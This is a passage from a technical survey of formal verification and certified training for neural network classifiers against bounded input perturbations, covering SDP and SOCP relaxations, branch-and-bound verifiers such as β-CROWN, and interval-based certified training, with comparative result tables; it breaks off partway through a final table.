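Setting λ = 1 proves y ≤ x1 + 1.25, and setting λ = 1/2 proves y ≤ x1 + 1, the best possible constant for this slope. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune λ along with α-CROWN's slopes. The result is an ordinary linear bound, which the verifier passes back to the previous layer.

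The proof that the constant is the best possible covers only a single ReLU layer and a ball centred on zero. The experiments used deeper networks, with 200 images for each. All the networks had been trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives a simple upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table includes a verifier based on that product.

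| Network | ReLUs | ℓ2 radius | No attack found | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 47 for α-CROWN. The Lipschitz product took 1.2 seconds in total, because one calculation covers all the images. Verifiers that add case splitting and cutting planes to α-CROWN took almost five minutes and certified at most 6 per cent. But the much simpler Lipschitz product, which suits networks trained in this way, also achieves much of SDP-CROWN's improvement over α-CROWN on these networks.

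Chiu and colleagues could run a full SDP only on the smallest network. It certified 53 per cent of the images, far more than SDP-CROWN's 32.5, but took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds. The 53 per cent may be too high. In their later comparison, on what they describe as the same network and radius, attacks showed that at most 50.5 per cent of the images were robust. SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN and the Lipschitz product have the same scores in both comparisons, so the images were probably the same too. If so, the full SDP wrongly certified some vulnerable images. A possible explanation is that it was solved with a low-rank method, which can give an invalid bound if it stops before reaching the true optimum.

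### When the weights distort the ball

Training for a small Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy. One small convolutional architecture for MNIST classifies 87.5 per cent of the images correctly when trained this way and 98.5 per cent when trained without the restriction. A verifier for ℓ2 changes would therefore be more useful if it also worked on unrestricted networks.

SDP-CROWN does much worse on those networks because it encloses each layer's pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, which can be far too wide when the weights stretch and tilt the ball. In the running example, the weights stretch every direction by √2, so a disc stays a disc. If the second neuron were instead a copy of the first, with z1 = z2 = x1 + x2, the pre-activations would lie on a line segment from (−√2, −√2) to (√2, √2), but SDP-CROWN would enclose the segment in a disc of radius 2.

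The difference h1 − h2 is always zero in this network, but the disc contains the points (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), where the difference is √2 and 0 respectively. Any linear upper bound that holds at both points must be at least √2/2, or about 0.71, at their midpoint, which is a pre-activation the network can produce. Limiting z1 and z2 to their intervals doesn't help, because both points satisfy those limits. This is an extreme case of ill-conditioned weights, which stretch some directions far more than others.

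Chiu and colleagues' affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses the problem by keeping the exact image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weights, which in this example is the line segment. For an ℓ2 ball of inputs, this image describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly, but in later layers it also includes errors from earlier ones. The method also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN, since the best slopes for a box may not be the best for a narrower set.

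Deriving a linear bound from this more precise shape again leads to an SDP. The SDP contains a large matrix M, built from the layer's weights, and needs a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of M. Computing and adjusting this condition exactly at every step would take too long. Affine-image SDP-CROWN replaces it with scaled diagonal dominance, a stricter condition that takes only sums to check:

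σ ≥ Mii + sum over j ≠ i of (lj/li)·|Mij|, for every row i.

The scale factors li can be any positive numbers. The matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has a largest eigenvalue of about 4.30. Equal scale factors give σ = 5, while the best choice, l2/l1 ≈ 0.30, gives 4.30. In general, the sums may overestimate the largest eigenvalue, which loosens the bound on the network but keeps it valid. The verifier tunes the scale factors together with its other parameters. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact in M only if some filter window covers both, so most of M's entries are zero and a GPU can compute the sums efficiently.

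The next table gives the share of images certified on five networks trained without the Lipschitz restriction.

| Network and training | ℓ2 radius | No attack found | α-CROWN | Best earlier method | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% |
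| CIFAR-10, adversarial (first) | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (second) | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% |

Chiu and colleagues report improvements of "17% to 57.5%" over earlier methods, measured in percentage points. The smallest gain was from 34.5 to 51.5 per cent of images certified (third row), and the largest was from 33 to 90.5 per cent (second row). The method certified between 1.5 and 2.9 times as many images as the best earlier one. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for the original SDP-CROWN. Adding case splitting raised the certified shares to between 42 and 96.5 per cent. The Lipschitz product certified no images on any of these networks.

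These five networks have only about 4,800 to 6,200 ReLUs, and the experiments used the exact image of the ellipsoid only in the first layer. On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, both versions of SDP-CROWN used the same simple balls, so the newer version's gains of 2 to 11.5 points don't come from the affine images. The largest gain was on the 200-ReLU network, and the gain on each of the two largest networks was 3 points. It is still unknown whether the method remains as tight on large unrestricted networks, and so far it supports only ReLU networks.

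### Requiring products to be nonnegative

The full SDP can be tightened. On the square it gives y ≤ 2.41, but the matrix entries at its optimum imply that the product (h1 − z1)(1 + x2) is about −0.29. No input in the square can produce this value, because h1 − z1 and 1 + x2 are never negative there.

A doubly non-negative relaxation rules out such solutions. It writes the problem in terms of nonnegative quantities, such as h, h − z and the distance from each input to its limits, and requires all their pairwise products to be nonnegative. In the running example, these constraints bring the bound below 2.41, but they don't make it exact, since a solution with y = 2.15 still satisfies all of them.

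Zhang and colleagues tested this relaxation on networks with two inputs and random weights, small enough that they could compute the exact answers for comparison. They report that it was exact in all but two cases, while the ordinary SDP was looser in wider or deeper networks. Whether the new relaxation is also exact on large, trained networks is an open question.

It requires even more computation than the ordinary SDP. A standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. The (DNN)² method avoids storing the whole matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns. This replaces n² unknowns with 2n, and the solving time grew far more slowly with network size. On the main test network, with ten hidden neurons, the method found the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases.

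But the problem in terms of Y is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a point that isn't optimal, where the value isn't a safe bound. Stopping α-CROWN or SDP-CROWN early, by contrast, still gives a safe bound. To find out whether a point is optimal, Zhang and colleagues run a second procedure. It never accepted a wrong answer in their tests, but it solves an SDP as large as the one they were trying to avoid, so proofs are still slow. They argue that a faster check should be possible because it doesn't need to solve that SDP completely.

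### Keeping only some of the products

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, instead leave out most of the products. They start with the triangle relaxation of every neuron and add at most 32 products per hidden layer. Some are products of two neurons in the same layer, and others are products of values from neighbouring layers. The selection favours unstable neurons with a wide range and a strong influence on the output.

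Each chosen product w = ab gets two kinds of constraint. The first consists of four linear inequalities, found by multiplying the distances of a and b from their limits, which can't be negative. The second is

w² ≤ A·B,

where A and B stand for a² and b². This is what the SDP's eigenvalue condition says about a 2 × 2 block of the matrix. A program with constraints of this kind is a second-order cone program (SOCP), which is much easier to solve than an SDP with one condition on the whole matrix. If all three relaxations use the same limits and linear constraints, the SOCP's bound always lies between those of the LP and the SDP.

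They compared the three on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, using the same design as the first network in the 2018 experiment and the same radius of 0.1. PGD attacks showed that at most 90 per cent of the images were robust.

| Verifier | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 12.3% | not reported |
| SOCP | 52.3% | 0.31 |
| SDP | 86.2% | 329 |
| LP, then SOCP, then SDP | 86.2% | 45 to 71 |

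The SOCP was about 1,000 times faster than the SDP, but it failed to certify more than a third of the images that the SDP certified. The speed-up also depends on a slow baseline, because the SDP that Raghunathan and colleagues used in 2018 took only about 25 minutes per image. In the last row, the verifier tries the methods from fastest to slowest for each wrong class until one succeeds. It stops as soon as the SDP fails for any class, since it then can't certify the image.

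The SOCP also ran on a CIFAR-10 network with about 20,000 ReLUs, beyond the usual range of full SDPs. Maleki and colleagues compared it with the case-splitting verifier α,β-CROWN on this network and on MNIST. The networks had been trained to be easy to certify. The SOCP's scores ranged from 0.3 points below α,β-CROWN's to 2.7 points above. On CIFAR-10, the two differed by at most two images out of 200, and the SOCP took about 305 seconds per image, compared with about 120 for α,β-CROWN.

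The SOCP had a clearer advantage on two MNIST networks tested at a larger radius than they had been trained for. It certified 8 and 7.3 per cent of the images, while α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte GPU. Attacks failed on 32 and 34 per cent of the images, so the SOCP left most of the possibly robust images unproven. The number of products fixes the SOCP's size in advance, whereas a verifier that splits the problem may have to store a growing number of unsolved cases. α,β-CROWN might have finished with more memory.

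## Can splitting the problem into cases close the remaining gap?

A relaxation that fails on the whole input set may succeed on each part of it. Branch and bound first bounds the output over all the allowed inputs. If that bound doesn't prove the property, it divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. It keeps dividing the unproven cases until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The method is sound because every bound is safe and the cases together cover all the allowed inputs.

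### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

A ReLU neuron is linear when z ≥ 0 and also when z ≤ 0, so its sign is a natural place to split. In the running example, the linear program gives y ≤ 3, which doesn't prove y ≤ 2. Splitting on z1 gives two cases:

- **z1 ≤ 0.** Here h1 = 0, and the chord for the other neuron gives y ≤ z2/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- **z1 ≥ 0.** Here h1 = z1, so y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3, which is no better than before.

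The verifier now splits the unproven case on z2. If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2. If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2. This proves the property with three cases, one fewer than in the first section's table, because the chord bound was tight enough to prove the z1 ≤ 0 case without splitting on z2. In large networks, proving a case before it is fully split can avoid very many cases.

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case, and a linear program finds its exact maximum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, even though the relaxation it uses is not. With n unstable neurons, it may need 2ⁿ cases, which is expected because the problem is NP-complete. If the search stops early, the largest upper bound among the current cases still holds for the whole input set. After the first split in the example, that bound is 3.

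### Splitting on the inputs

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes, which narrows the range of every pre-activation and so shrinks the triangles. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

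Input splitting can leave a small error that neuron splitting removes. In a box of width s at the square's corner (1, 1), z2 lies between −s and s, and the chord allows h2 to be s/2 at the corner, so the upper limit on y is 2 + s/2. Smaller boxes bring the limit as close to 2 as we like, but they never prove y ≤ 2. This matters only when the true maximum equals the threshold. For example, boxes of width 0.02 at the corners are small enough to prove y ≤ 2.01.

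### How β-CROWN bounds thousands of cases at once

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. Bound propagation is much faster, but backward substitution has no step that uses the condition z1 ≥ 0. It replaces h1 with z1 and then minimises over the whole square. The lower bound on y becomes

y ≥ z1 + α·z2 = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2,

whose minimum is −2 for every α between 0 and 1. Before the split, the lower bound was 0.

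Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restore the missing condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 ≥ 0, subtracting β·z1 can only lower the right-hand side, so

y ≥ z1 + α·z2 − β·z1.

Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives y ≥ 0 again. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the β multipliers together with α-CROWN's slopes. For a neuron split to z ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·z instead. If the limits on the pre-activations stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

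The multipliers also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 lies between 0.5 and 1. Then z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ 1, so the two neurons can't both be off. In the case where both are supposed to be off, y = 0, and a multiplier β on each condition gives

y ≤ −β·z1 − β·z2 = −2β·x1 ≤ −β.

Raising β lowers this bound without limit, which can happen only if the case is empty, so the verifier discards it. Without the multipliers, the verifier would need an LP solver to detect empty cases and be complete.

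All the cases use the same weights, so a GPU can process many of them in one batch. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network with a one-hour limit. An LP-based verifier examined about 1,000 cases per property in 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36 per cent of the properties. β-CROWN, with the same rule for choosing splits, examined about 510,000 cases per property in 226 seconds on average and timed out on 6 per cent. β-CROWN therefore examined roughly 2,250 cases per second, compared with one every two seconds for the LP-based verifier, although the LP results came from an earlier paper and probably different hardware.

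The next table comes from a separate test on 1,000 images per network. It gives the percentage of images certified by CROWN or DeepPoly without splitting, by PRIMA with joint constraints, and by β-CROWN with splitting.

| Network | No splitting | PRIMA | β-CROWN | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 fully connected | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
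| MNIST, 8 × 200 fully connected | 25.9 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

On the first network, splitting decides nearly every image that the relaxation left undecided, but on the 8 × 200 network almost 18 per cent of the images remain undecided.

Splitting with a loose relaxation also did better than using a tight one without splitting. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with Dathathri and colleagues' 2020 SDP method on seven networks. β-CROWN certified more images on all of them, and took between 6 and 50 seconds per image, while the SDP method took more than 20 hours. On one MNIST network, β-CROWN certified 70.5 per cent of images and the SDP method certified 43.4 per cent.

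### The mixed-integer alternative

Instead of writing its own search, a verifier can hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable q, equal to 1 when the neuron is on, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ M·q
h ≤ z + M(1 − q)

The constant M must be at least as large as both |l| and u. The inequalities force h = 0 when q = 0 and h = z when q = 1.

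Mixed-integer solvers begin by letting q take any value between 0 and 1. In the running example, M = 2, and adding the last two inequalities gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the chord h ≤ z/2 + 1. So the solver starts from the same triangle as the other methods and then runs its own branch and bound. General solvers do this on CPUs, and one timed out on 68 per cent of the 100-property test. They remain useful on small networks, where α,β-CROWN still uses one after computing tight limits with α-CROWN.

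SART, the encoding by Xu and colleagues that beat PRIMA in an earlier comparison, needs fewer binary variables. In the running example, both outputs enter y with a positive weight, so minimising y pushes each h down to the larger of 0 and z. This is the correct ReLU value, so no binary variable is needed. Maximising y pushes each h up, so both binary variables are needed. In general, a neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable for only one of the two limits on y, which halves the total for that layer. Neurons in earlier layers still need one for both limits.

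On 100 MNIST images and a network of five layers with 50 neurons each, the encoding alone reduced the number of timeouts only from 19 to 17. Xu and colleagues get more from it by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last, which tightens the limits for later layers. Their verifier, LayerABS, had up to 40 per cent fewer timeouts than β-CROWN, but the largest network they list has nine layers of 200 neurons.

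### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. The inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 from the section on joint constraints are cuts, and together they prove y ≤ 2 without splitting. Mixed-integer solvers routinely generate cuts. GCP-CROWN uses them in bound propagation by giving each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split.

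BICCOS finds its cuts during the search. When the verifier proves a case, it has learned that no counterexample has that combination of neuron signs. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, write the resulting cut as

(sum of r over the neurons set on) − (sum of r over the neurons set off) ≤ (number set on) − 1,

where r is a relaxed on/off indicator between 0 and 1. In the running example, proving the case with z1 on and z2 off gives r1 − r2 ≤ 0, which rules out r1 = 1 and r2 = 0. In a large network, the same two neurons may come up in thousands of other branches, and the cut applies in all of them. It is most useful when it involves few neurons, because a cut on 30 neurons excludes only a tiny part of the search.

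The gains depend heavily on the network. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 20 to 25 out of 30. On a set of larger CIFAR-100 networks, BICCOS raised the certified share only from 59.5 to 60.5 per cent.

### Tightening the limits inside each case

β-CROWN could in principle recompute the limits on every hidden neuron after each split. Zhou and colleagues explain that this takes too long, so earlier implementations kept the limits from the start of the search and tuned only the final bound. For one network with three hidden layers, recomputing everything can take 10 seconds per case.

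Clip-and-Verify tightens the limits in about 0.3 seconds in that example by reusing inequalities the verifier has already computed. In the running example, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 2 wherever x1 ≤ 0, so only the half with x1 between 0 and 1 needs more work. Tightening the chords on that half, much as INVPROP does, proves the property up to x1 = 0.5. The next round extends the proof to x1 = 0.75, and each round halves the unproven strip without any splits.

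Splitting on a neuron also adds inequalities. Suppose x1 is now at least 0.5 and the verifier takes the case z1 ≤ 0. Then x2 ≤ −x1 ≤ −0.5, which shrinks the box, and z2 = x1 − x2 is at least 1, so the second neuron becomes stable.

Zhou and colleagues shrink the box with a simple formula. They call this relaxed clipping because the smaller box still includes some inputs that violate the inequality. Complete clipping applies the inequality directly to the limits of selected neurons. With one inequality, the dual problem has a single multiplier, and the method finds its exact best value by sorting a list of candidates. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial LP solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

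The table shows the number of cases and the total time on three benchmarks that use input splitting. In the last column, the verifier uses both kinds of clipping.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
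| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the cases but only 27 per cent of the time, because each remaining case took longer. In the last row it nearly doubled the time. The number of properties proved hardly changed, with one more on ACAS Xu and none on the others. (The times without clipping may come from different hardware, since the paper marks that row as taken from a competition report.)

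Clipping helped more on harder problems. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases. With a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours.

### Choosing where to split

A poor choice of split near the start of the search makes the verifier solve nearly the same problem twice. A common rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the default in α,β-CROWN, takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and computes bounds for both sides of each split.

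*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels. For each candidate, the verifier tries the split, tries a further split on each side, and scores the outcome. In Marabou, a split that stabilises *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilising 5 on each side scores 2.3, while 9 and 1 scores only 0.8, because the verifier has to prove both sides and the side with one newly stable neuron is still hard. The trials take time, so the verifier uses lookahead only for the first few levels of the search, where a good choice affects the most cases.

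Davis and colleagues report up to 57 per cent more solved instances, a figure from one benchmark in Marabou, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. Changing a depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved to 36, so part of the gain may be luck. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved one more instance on two of the six benchmarks and no more on the others, but it was 15 to 24 per cent faster on the problems that needed a search.

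Trial splits also produce facts that the verifier can reuse. If a neuron is on in both halves of a split, it is on everywhere. Davis and Wu prove that this inference holds for any sound bounding method, and they use such facts in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Davis and colleagues use the inference in Marabou but call it unsound in α,β-CROWN, whose bounds can get looser after a split, though a looser bound is still valid. Davis and Wu also collect implications, such as "if z1 is off, z2 must be on" in the strip where x1 ≥ 0.5, and use them to shorten cuts and discard impossible cases.

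In Marabou, these additions reduced ACAS Xu timeouts from 40 to 15 and raised the number of MNIST properties proved from 102 to 137. The effect on α,β-CROWN was again smaller. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of cases fell by 71 per cent, but proofs rose only from 95 to 97.

### Activation functions without straight pieces

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but a curved function such as tanh stays curved after a split. GenBaB, another part of α,β-CROWN, therefore allows splits at any point s, with one case for z ≤ s and one for z ≥ s, and relaxes the function again in each case.

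On [−2, 2], the narrowest band between two parallel lines that contains tanh is 0.40 high. Splitting at 0 reduces this to 0.28, and further splits at −1 and 1 reduce it to at most 0.08. As with input splitting, more splits can make the error as small as needed but not zero. The splits also yield inequalities for clipping. On a small vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, clipping raised the certified share from 59 to 61 per cent and halved the average time.

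### Where the search runs out of time

At 2,250 cases per second, a verifier can check about 8 million cases in an hour, enough to cover every on/off pattern of 22 unstable neurons but not 23. Verifiers succeed on networks with thousands of ReLUs only because they can prove most cases after a few splits. When they can't, faster methods help little. In its best result, clipping removes 96 per cent of the cases, making the search 27 times smaller. If each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, five more neurons are enough to cancel that gain.

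The lookahead experiments show how quickly verification gets harder as networks grow. Davis and colleagues ran Marabou on 500 properties for each of three fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per property.

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Unsolved with BaBSR | Unsolved with lookahead added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 43.8% | 42.8% |
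| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 50.4% | 49.2% |

A larger radius has a similar effect because it makes more neurons unstable. On the normally trained MNIST network in Salman and colleagues' experiment, the mixed-integer solver left 3.3 per cent of images undecided at a radius of 0.02 and 28.3 per cent at 0.03.

Newer verifiers have extended this limit but not removed it. Using cuts and clipping together, α,β-CROWN certified 76 per cent of the images on one of Zhou and colleagues' MNIST networks, where at most 76.5 per cent could be robust. It certified 51.5 per cent on a larger CIFAR-10 network and 65.5 per cent on the CIFAR-100 networks, where the upper bounds were 65 and 84 per cent. Each image had a time limit of a few minutes, so longer runs would settle some of the remaining images, but each further split can double the work.

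## What does it cost in accuracy to have a model that can be certified?

Every unstable neuron can double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so it helps to train a network that has few of them. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because it rewards only correct answers on the training images and doesn't limit how far the pre-activations can move when the pixels change. Training on PGD attacks makes a network harder to fool, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a verifier can usually still certify only a small share of inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, because a formula gives the distance from an input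 to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

In the running example, subtracting a constant c, between 0 and 2, from both pre-activations makes the network easier to certify. The true maximum of y becomes 2 − c and the interval bound becomes 4 − 2c, so the gap between them shrinks as c grows. At c = 2, both neurons are off for every allowed input. The bound is then exact, but y is always 0 and no longer depends on the input.

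### Training on a proven bound

The usual loss for training a classifier is the cross-entropy,

ln(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(−mi)),

where mi is the score of the correct class minus the score of class i. For a robust network, we would like to minimise the largest value of this loss over the ball around each training image, but computing that value is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the margins at an image found by PGD, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses proven lower limits on the margins, which gives an upper bound.

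Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 2 on the original image. PGD finds a change to the image that lowers the margin to 0.5, and interval arithmetic proves only that the margin never falls below −1. The loss is 0.13 for the original image, 0.47 for the attack and 1.31 at the proven limit, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 1.31.

Gowal and colleagues introduced interval bound propagation (IBP), a training method that computes certified bounds with interval arithmetic. To keep training stable, they raised the perturbation radius from zero to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN only for the final bound, so its running time grows linearly with the network's depth rather than quadratically.

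Minimising such a loose bound restricts the network severely and lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Two newer methods weaken the restriction by bringing attacks back in. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging image and then propagates a small box around it, whose sides are a fraction τ of the full ball's. MTL-IBP adds the two losses:

α·(certified loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).

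With α = 0.1, the example above has a loss of 0.56.

Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a safe upper bound on the worst-case loss, but neither has to be, because a separate verifier checks the trained network on the full ball. The verifier has to be strong. In figures collected by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, an incomplete verifier certified the original MTL-IBP network on 51 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while a complete one certified it on 63 per cent.

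The extra attacks also lengthen training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports training times of 77 minutes for IBP and 183 minutes for MTL-IBP, but MTL-IBP raised clean accuracy from 61.5 to 71.5 per cent and verified accuracy from 49.5 to 57 per cent.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In experiments, a tighter relaxation often gives a worse loss function for training, which Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. The result is surprising because a tighter relaxation penalises the network less for violations that can't happen. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations and certified it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one normally trained network, plotted the share of images certified against the radius, and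 took the area under the curve.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Loss is continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

Interval arithmetic also came first in four of their five other combinations of dataset and network, and lost the fifth by 0.7 points.

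hBox treats unstable neurons as interval arithmetic does but tracks dependence exactly elsewhere, so it is always at least as tight. Any network that intervals can certify, hBox can certify too. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never do worse. The fault must lie in the search for good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why gradient descent struggles.

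The first problem is that the proven bound can be discontinuous in the weights. Take a network with one weight w that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. Write z for the ReLU's input and h for its output. CROWN bounds h from below with the line that gives the relaxation the smaller area, so it switches lines when w crosses zero. Just below zero it uses h ≥ 0 and proves a lower bound of 1. Just above zero it uses h ≥ z and proves a lower bound of only about 0. There, following the gradient to raise the bound increases w, although decreasing w to just below zero would raise the bound by about 1. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 on both sides.

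Sensitivity, the other proposed cause, describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ and follow the effect through the network. With intervals, the output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and the zonotope method divide by u − l at each unstable neuron, and later layers combine these fractions into ratios of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula allows polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

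Jovanović and colleagues also tested discontinuity separately by deliberately loosening interval arithmetic. Widening every neuron's interval by 1 at each end lowered the certified share on MNIST to 80 per cent. They then widened the intervals by amounts that were always less than 1 but jumped as the limits changed, which made the bounds tighter than under the constant widening but discontinuous. The certified share rose slightly, to 81.8 per cent, when there were few jumps, but with very many it fell to 57 per cent and varied widely between runs. The tighter relaxations were hard to repair because removing one discontinuity usually loosened the bounds or created another, and no repaired version beat plain intervals.

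### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima in the loss are to blame, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them, and proves that this average is continuous even where the original loss jumps. One of the paper's methods estimates the slope of the average from loss values alone, using 256 randomly altered copies of the network at each step. The table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer convolutional network.

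| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |

Smoothing puts DeepPoly ahead of interval training at the small radii, as the explanation predicts, but not at the large radii. The comparison is also imperfect because the smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network and the ordinary runs did not. But interval training got worse under the same procedure, so the different starting point can't explain the whole change in ranking.

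A version that needs less computation averages gradients at two altered copies. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.2 to 54.9 per cent, ahead of MTL-IBP at 53.8. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP, which reached only 45.4 per cent, so the paradox is common but not universal. DeepPoly training is still too slow for the seven-layer networks with the best scores.

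Balauca and colleagues say that other causes may remain. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points to propagation tightness, or how closely interval bounds match a network's true ranges, which IBP-based training improves and other methods do not. In the running example, interval arithmetic overestimates the range of y because it misses that the effects of x2 cancel. If both neurons computed x1 + x2, the true range of y would be [0, 4] and interval arithmetic would find it exactly. Training on interval bounds favours weights whose effects don't cancel.

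According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), intervals are the preferred method for training, and tighter relaxations are preferred inside complete verifiers.

### The price at ℓ∞ radii

A training method can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so a single score per method is not enough to compare them. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the best trade-offs between the two. For each method, they tuned all the settings together over 300 training runs, then checked the most promising networks with α,β-CROWN. From the results they list, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for each method, giving its clean accuracy first and its certified accuracy second. All the certificates are deterministic. Tiny ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes.

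| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
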